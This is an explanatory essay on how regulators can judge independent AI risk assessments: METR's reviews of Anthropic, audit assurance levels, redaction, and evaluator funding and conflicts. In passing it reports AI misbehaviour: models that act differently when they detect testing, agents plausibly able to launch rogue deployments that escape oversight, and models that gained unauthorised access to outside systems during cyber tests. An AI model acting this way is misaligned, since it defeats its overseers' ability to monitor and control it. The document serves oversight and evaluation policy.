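One of this procedure's two serious weaknesses is that the group usually chooses what to test, and the agency can't apply a threshold to a risk that nobody examined. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment that Anthropic published in August 2026, criticises the company for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threat models. A hospital regulator could agree with every estimate in such an assessment and still learn little about the danger it cares about most. It is best to agree on the list of risks before testing starts, and to ask afterwards what the group considered and left out.

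The other weakness is that many AI risks have no agreed probability. The evaluator can count break-ins, but nobody can count past cases of people losing control of a very capable AI system. The probability of harm from break-ins also depends on how many criminals would try, how well hospitals defend themselves, and how quickly they would recover, so even a good count of break-ins isn't enough to calculate it. Experts have to estimate these things by judgement, and a figure such as 4% can make the result look more certain than it is.

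An agency can still ask experts whether the risk is high enough to justify a pause, which is easier than estimating the risk precisely. Suppose a needless pause in developing a model would cost $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A pause is then justified if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.1%. An expert who refuses to choose between 2% and 20% may still be quite sure that it is above 0.1%. If experts disagree even about that, the agency can't use the formula to decide. It could instead agree in advance on a measurable warning sign and on what it will do if the sign appears.

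### METR's review of Anthropic's automated R&D section

Anthropic has set itself a warning sign of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other dangers, what might happen if AI automates research and development, including AI research. Very fast progress could shift power within or between countries, or leave people unable to control the systems. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company was noticeably less sure than before, because its models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

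*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for the warning threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

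METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report along with other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These statements are consistent because crossing the threshold means that research has sped up a lot, and much more would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

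On the same day the group published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains much of the public evidence. Some of the main statements from the two documents can be sorted like this:

| Statement | Type | Choices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators implies a speed-up of 1.97 times | Finding | Which indicator to use |
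| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Finding | Which models to include and how to model task difficulty |
| By October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up | Finding, but a subjective estimate | How to weigh conflicting evidence |
| Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July | Finding, measured against Anthropic's own line | Where to draw the line, and what "plausible" means |
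| Catastrophic risk was low | Verdict | How much risk counts as low |

Even the statements that look most factual depend on choices of method, as Douglas would expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR could have chosen a less or more alarming headline number without making anything up. It deserves credit for publishing the alternatives, since readers who distrust its choices can see how much those choices affect the result.

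The figure of 1.97 illustrates inductive risk in communication. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but "less than two" guards against a false alarm and "roughly two" against a missed warning. METR's wording seems better for an early warning threshold, where missing a warning is usually the worse mistake.

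Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold is mostly a question of fact, but setting the threshold at a doubling was a value judgement. Anthropic made that judgement itself, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes since its previous report. A regulator that wanted an earlier warning could set its own threshold at 1.5 times and apply it to METR's measurements. It would also have to check the baseline METR used for comparison, which was the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow then, the speed-up would look bigger than it was.

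The regulator can use the threshold formula to decide how to respond to "plausible". If ignoring a real warning would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false one, the regulator should respond once the probability that the warning is real passes 10%. METR attached no number to "plausible" in its headline conclusion, but most people would use the word for something more likely than 10%.

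The word "low" is harder to act on. A legislator who would accept at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe should restrict the models if "low" means 1%, and allow them if it means 0.01%. She can't tell which it means from METR's headline. She could reasonably ask METR for at least an order of magnitude, and METR would probably be free to give one, since it reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk without restriction.

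Outside readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than the benchmark analysis it was able to publish. He may be right, but METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers who accept the 80% figure are therefore deferring to METR's judgement about the facts, even if they set aside its verdict.

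The legislator should also check the date and scope of each statement. METR's verdict of low risk covers models from 15 July, almost four months before the review came out, and doesn't extend to anything Anthropic has built since. The estimate of a doubling is for October and applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Such details are easily lost. The news agency AP (2026) summed up the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or three times.

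A group can agree with a verdict without accepting the argument for it. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this.

### Whose values experts should use

A large agency can ask for estimates of a model's risk and apply its own threshold, but most people will only hear that the model is "safe" or "dangerous". Somebody has to make the value judgement about how much risk counts as safe. Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus argue in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?* (2019) that to fully trust scientists in such cases, you need to believe they are honest and competent and also have good reason to think they weighed the possible mistakes against each other roughly as you would.

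One proposal is for experts to declare their values so that listeners can adjust for them. The agency relies on this when it asks for the evaluator's threshold. It works less well for the public, because a patient who knows that an evaluator is cautious still doesn't know what a less cautious one would have concluded, unless she can redo the analysis.

Stephen John's *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015) suggests another approach, in which scientists speaking to the public should assert only what meets a fixed, high standard of evidence. People with very different values could then rely on what they hear, but they would learn very little when scientists said nothing. If an evaluator called a model dangerous only when it was 95% sure, the patients' group would hear nothing about a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous, although it would want to restrict that model.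 So a high standard makes sense for announcing established facts but not for warning people about unlikely disasters.

Andrew Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values: A Better Foundation for Public Trust in Science* (2021) that when scientists can't avoid a value judgement, they should generally base it on the values of the public or its representatives instead of their own. Someone who disagrees with those values could still accept the result as a fair basis for policy, much as she accepts a law she voted against. The US Department of Transportation already does something similar by publishing an official figure for the value of preventing a death, so an analyst assessing a new safety rule doesn't have to pick one.

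The legislature in the hospital case could do the same by voting for a 2% threshold and telling the evaluator to use it. The evaluator would then call a model acceptable or unacceptable by the state's standard, even if it disagreed with that standard, and could add its own opinion under a separate heading.

This is harder when the public hasn't made up its mind. Few voters have considered how many useful AI systems they would give up to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and an evaluator that has to guess their answer may well guess something close to its own. Developers also sell the same model in many countries, whose publics may want different things, and an AI catastrophe might harm people in a country that had no say. If no legislature has set a threshold, the evaluator can report its verdict under several, for example that the model is acceptable if the limit is a 5% risk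 but unacceptable if the limit is 1%.

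## Checking competence, access and freedom to publish

Separating findings from a risk threshold helps the state agency only if the findings are right. The agency's evaluator might be bad at testing, might never have seen the evidence that mattered, or might have seen it but had no right to publish it. The agency's small staff can't repeat the tests, so they have to check for these problems indirectly.

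### How a non-expert can judge an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't follow either one's technical reasoning. He thought the novice could still have good reasons to prefer one of them, and suggested looking at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. AI evaluation is so young that several of these offer little help.

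A novice who can't judge an **argument** directly can still watch how experts handle objections. If one expert keeps answering objections that the other ignores, that is some evidence in the first one's favour, though Goldman warned that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. The agency can apply the same test to a written report by checking whether it raises the obvious objections to its own results. METR's November assessment of Anthropic does well on this test. Brinsa recounts that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that its team was not unanimous. An evaluator that wanted to cause alarm would have emphasised the staff's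 figure. Heavy redaction takes away much of this kind of evidence, because nobody can weigh an argument whose premises are secret.

**Agreement among experts** counts for less when they copy each other, as Goldman showed using probabilities. In the earlier example, a pass from the neutral group lowered the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. A second pass, from an equally good group that makes its mistakes independently, would lower it to about 0.5%. If the second group only repeats the first group's verdict, the chance stays at 2.4%.

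Real AI evaluators are somewhere in between. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that their results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards. The evaluators also work together. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a legislator who hears the same recommendation from all three may not have heard three independent opinions.

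Credentials are even less useful. Anyone can check whether an accountant has a licence, but Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors in January 2026. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

For now, the closest thing an evaluator has to a licence is being trusted with a developer's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security. The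 disclosure is reassuring, but a developer's trust is an imperfect credential because developers may also prefer evaluators who are easy to get along with.

Interests are easier for an outsider to check than competence, since money and jobs leave records. METR, for example, is funded by donations and publishes its conflict of interest policy. Goldman added that a whole community of experts can share a bias, which comparing its members with each other won't reveal. That could easily happen in AI evaluation, given the kind of people who are drawn to it.

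Goldman thought **track record** might be the novice's best evidence. Anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can assess today, such as the prediction of an eclipse. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, along with tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that METR has plenty of experience, but not that its verdicts were right.

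Low-risk verdicts are especially hard to score. Suppose an evaluator judges ten models to be low risk and none causes a catastrophe. The chance of that is about 90% if each model carries a 1% risk, and 99.9% if each carries a 0.01% risk. So ten models without a catastrophe hardly help to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

Smaller claims are easier to check. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times, which the companies could confirm or deny. Forecasts can also help. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect the substantial acceleration it later found at Anthropic. This counts against METR as a forecaster but makes the finding more believable, because the team wasn't just confirming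 what it already thought.

### How much an evaluator can see

Even an excellent evaluator can report only on what a developer lets it examine. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's access can only send requests to a released model and read the replies. If the model fails to break into the test hospital's network, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the developer's safeguards stopped it. Testing a version with the safeguards off would show which, and testing it before release would give the agency time to act.

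Testing from the outside also becomes less informative as models improve. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them and may change their behaviour. This matters most in tests for deception, where good behaviour may reveal little about what the model will do afterwards. Apollo therefore wants white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its replies. A smaller step is to show them the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

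An evaluator also needs records and interviews to find out how a company uses and monitors its models. If it receives only the documents it requests, it can miss information it didn't know to request. An evaluator embedded in the company is more likely to come across things that nobody thought to mention.

A company can give an incomplete account without lying. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, partly because it was assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others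 of similar severity. An evaluator that had relied on the July account would have unknowingly repeated the wrong number of incidents.

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. At the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. For the hospital test, the levels would mean roughly this:

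| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a pass could rule out | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides about one system | The tested model easily breaks into the network under test conditions | The company left out something important |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Careless practices elsewhere in the company make the result misleading | The company hid something that its records don't reveal |
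| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | Most mistakes and simple attempts at concealment | A well-prepared deception |
| AAL-4 | Almost nothing on trust | Any deception large enough to matter | An honest misjudgement of future risks |

The paper rated best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. So when a company announces that it has passed an independent audit, the agency should assume that the auditor accepted much of what the company told it without verifying it.

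That may be good enough if the agency mostly worries about honest mistakes, since an AAL-2 audit would catch many of them. But if the agency thinks a developer might deliberately mislead the auditor, it should not treat a pass as conclusive, even from a competent and honest auditor.

### Three METR assessments compared

Three assessments that METR carried out in 2026 combined access and company control in very different ways.

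METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' security measures. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

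The review that METR published on 20 October was much smaller. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The section covers the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

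Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that the "low" risk rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. A legislator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this.

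For the assessment of 5 November, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models' benchmark scores. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had more direct contact with internal models in the pilot, although it learned far more about how Anthropic does research in the November assessment.

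| | Pilot, February to March | Misalignment review, 20 October | Acceleration assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic |
| Duration | One-month assessment window | "Relatively lightweight" review | Eleven weeks |
| Company's rights | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not veto the public report | Redact or veto | Redact any non-public information |
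| What companies removed | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main conclusion | Small rogue deployments were plausible, highly robust ones were not | Risk was probably low, but Anthropic's report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |

How much a company redacts depends partly on how much the evaluator saw, so redactions alone don't show how free the evaluator was to publish. The October review was redacted the least and the November assessment the most, but Anthropic had less reason to redact the October review because the reviewers had seen much less. A company will probably show an evaluator more if it can control what the evaluator publishes, so the agency may have to choose between an evaluator that saw a lot and one that can publish everything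 it saw.

### How company control affects a report

METR was unusually open about the pilot's weaknesses. It acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

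Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is ordinary editing. The missing comparisons are a greater loss to a regulator, who would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted that this was subjective. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

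METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a good reason to believe what the report contains and to infer little from what it leaves out. A company that METR doesn't criticise may still have done badly.

The pilot created a different problem by letting companies exit silently. A company that disliked how it was going could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have learned that the company had taken part. A veto right can have the same effect if nobody outside knows that a review exists.

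In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why hiding bad news often fails. Buyers who know that a seller could prove its claims take silence as a bad sign, but only if they also know that the seller has something to disclose.

Suppose the neutral evaluator reviews half of 1,000 models, of which 10% are dangerous, and developers block every unfavourable review. If the agency finds no published review of a model but knows that the evaluator reviewed it, the agency can infer that the model failed and has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If the agency doesn't know whether the model was reviewed, the chance is only 15%, because most models without a published review were never reviewed. Requiring developers to announce every outside assessment when it begins would largely solve this problem.

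Company control can also make a published report too favourable. Suppose an embedded evaluator has such extensive access that it passes 90% of safe models and only 5% of dangerous ones. A pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the evaluator's relationship with the company leads it to pass the model whatever it finds. A pass would then lower the chance of danger only to 1.7%.

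That is nearly three times the risk, but it's still lower than the 2.4% that remains after a pass from the neutral group, which we can think of as outside testers under no pressure. In this example, the embedded evaluator's pass is more reassuring until the chance of distortion reaches about 16%. So an agency shouldn't dismiss embedded evaluators just because a company has some influence over them. But it should try to find out how much, since even a small chance of distortion can cancel most of the benefit of better access.

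The right to redact is less worrying than the right to veto if the evaluator can tell readers about the redactions. For the November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on hidden information. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

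### Anthropic's reasons and its terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

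These reasons are plausible, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should take them seriously. If Anthropic has found a way to double its rate of progress, publishing the method could make the risk worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors and could hide embarrassing facts. Readers can't tell which of these purposes a given redaction serves.

Someone who has seen the full text can at least judge whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR (2026) did in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the complete November assessment. A legislature with that power doesn't have to defer as much as an ordinary reader, though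 it would need staff who could understand what they received.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't share everything with the public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does and to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with it as evaluators.

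Anthropic's announcement says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators will find it hard to avoid operational dependence entirely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six are using the company's equipment and workspace. Anthropic could presumably take these away.

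EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. That sounds narrower than its right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but much depends on who decides what is sensitive. An agency that wants to rely on these evaluators should ask whether anyone can overrule Anthropic when METR objects to a redaction. It should also ask whether METR may tell a regulator what it can't tell the public, and whether METR may disclose that Anthropic has refused a request or ended the arrangement.

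Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If another evaluator could repeat METR's tests under the same confidentiality rules, the public would not have to rely on one group's reading of secret evidence. The November assessment would be harder to repeat than a count of break-ins, because much of METR's conclusion came from interviews and judgement.

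### What a report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. An organisation thinking of deferring to the evaluator also needs to know how the report came about. The state agency should look for the following:

- which models and risks the report covers, the date on which its conclusions held, and what would make them out of date (a new model can do so within days)
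- what the evaluator examined for itself and what it accepted from the company
- what access the evaluator asked for but didn't get
- how many people worked on the assessment and for how long
- whether the company could redact, delay or veto the report, or withdraw silently, and whether it used any of these rights
- which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see
- what the evaluator changed after the company read a draft
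- whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusions
- how likely the evaluator's methods were to detect a higher risk if there was one
- who paid for the work, including any free use of the company's models.

The agency can manage without an exact staff count, but other omissions are more serious. If the evaluator won't say whether the company had a veto, the agency should assume that it did. If the evaluator can't say whether its methods would have detected a serious danger, the agency shouldn't treat the evaluator's failure to find one as evidence that the model is safe.

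## Checking who pays, appoints and employs the group

An evaluator that is competent, has the access it needs and is free to publish can still slant its report to please whoever pays it. The state agency can allow for goals it knows about, but it can't correct for a conflict of interest in the same way, because it doesn't know which findings the conflict has changed, or by how much.

### Why a conflict is worse than a difference in goals

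An evaluator that dislikes risk is cautious about every model, but one with a conflict of interest is under the most pressure when a model is dangerous, which is when the agency most needs the truth. The developer of a dangerous model may gain a great deal from a false pass, whereas the developer of a safe one hardly needs favours because an honest evaluator will probably pass it anyway. The developer can also increase the pressure by offering the evaluator more work.

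The agency could respond by trusting every pass a little less, but that would also discount honest evaluators' reports and give those evaluators less reason to stay honest.

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can make a published pass less reliable, even if nobody lies. Suppose a developer can hire any of five groups, each of which, like the neutral group described earlier, passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The developer tries them one after another until it gets a pass, and publishes only that result. If the groups make their mistakes independently, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe model is almost certain to get one. If 10% of models are dangerous, a model with a published pass then has a 7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.4% if the developer could use only one group.

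### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

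Everyone involved nevertheless thought the reports were unreliable. Some plants could buy one for $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but the average price was about $480, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

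- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

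Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, the auditors had wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

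The reform cut this false reporting by about 80% but didn't end it. Under the new system, 39% of the particulate readings that auditors reported were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, so honest reports changed what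 plants did only where the regulator was willing to act on them.

The reformed plants got every part of the reform, so the experiment can't show which part made the difference. It does show that the reform didn't work only by attracting honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the reformed plants. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

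Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor that expects some checks may still want a reputation for leniency. So a legislature that adopted only the cheapest part shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

The result applies best to AI tests that someone else can repeat. A count of break-ins to a test hospital network is much like a pollution reading, and a second team could rerun the test on a random fifth of models. METR's judgement about the pace of research at Anthropic would be much harder to recheck.

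Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few groups that can test their models. Random assignment might send a biology specialist to test for cyberattacks, and an evaluator could need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors first have to learn how a client works.

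The largest difference is legal. A Gujarati plant that refused its audit risked closure, but most AI developers let evaluators in voluntarily and could turn away one they hadn't picked. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators will become more honest if developers stop choosing and paying them, but it gives little indication of how large the improvement would be in AI.

### Credit ratings before 2008

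Gujarat's auditors were mostly obscure firms selling cheap reports. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, were large, famous firms with reputations to lose, but they still seem to have favoured the customers who paid them.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In the early 1970s, the rating agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, starting with Moody's and followed by Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

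Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported. The CDOs with the largest excess later suffered the worst downgrades.

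If the agency only made honest mistakes about a new kind of investment, those mistakes shouldn't depend on who was paying. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. They also cite a study in which an agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the colleagues who rated them for customers.

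AI evaluation may come to resemble credit rating more than auditing in Gujarat. If a commercial auditor had three frontier developers as equal clients, losing one would cut its income from them by a third. Protecting its reputation would give it some reason to resist pressure from clients, but the credit rating agencies had the same reason.

### METR's money and access

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The rule on employees used to be looser. In an older fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

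METR gets its money from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small amount from its contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

METR names many of its donors but doesn't list how much each gave, so readers can't tell whether METR could afford to lose its largest donor. The research group Epoch AI discloses more. Its *Funders* page gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving also gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, and METR has since deliberately moved away from depending on any single source.

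A ban on company money also doesn't cover money from a company's shareholders. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt as investors in its 2021 funding round. An agency relying on METR's work could reasonably ask how much they gave and whether they still hold Anthropic shares, though these ties are not evidence that either has tried to influence METR.

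METR depends on developers more for access than for money. It receives a large amount of free model use, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. With $71 million it could probably pay for much of that use. But only a model's developer can sell it access to an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse.

A company can still influence an evaluation it doesn't pay for. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had ten business days of access and relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

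Other evaluators prefer to be paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges its clients a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation.

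These are sensible rules, but a developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire a different evaluator. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The change could add pressure to grow. METR's reliance on donations seems safer as long as donors keep giving generously.

Neither arrangement stops researchers from wanting jobs at the companies they assess. Barnes wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers and must compete with those companies' soaring pay. Many of METR's researchers could therefore one day want such a job.

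### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

METR itself disclosed the facts behind the first charge. In a passage that Gyges quotes, it said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also said that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes that METR would probably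 have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules.

Whether that is right depends on details the disclosure leaves out. If two researchers have close friends at Anthropic, METR can keep them off its Anthropic work, but it can't do that if most of its senior staff have close friends there. The agency should ask which of these is closer to the truth, and whether anyone with such ties worked on the report it is considering.

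The shared office is easier to fix, since METR can now afford its own. But if METR moved, its staff would probably miss things they now learn from talking to developers' staff every day.

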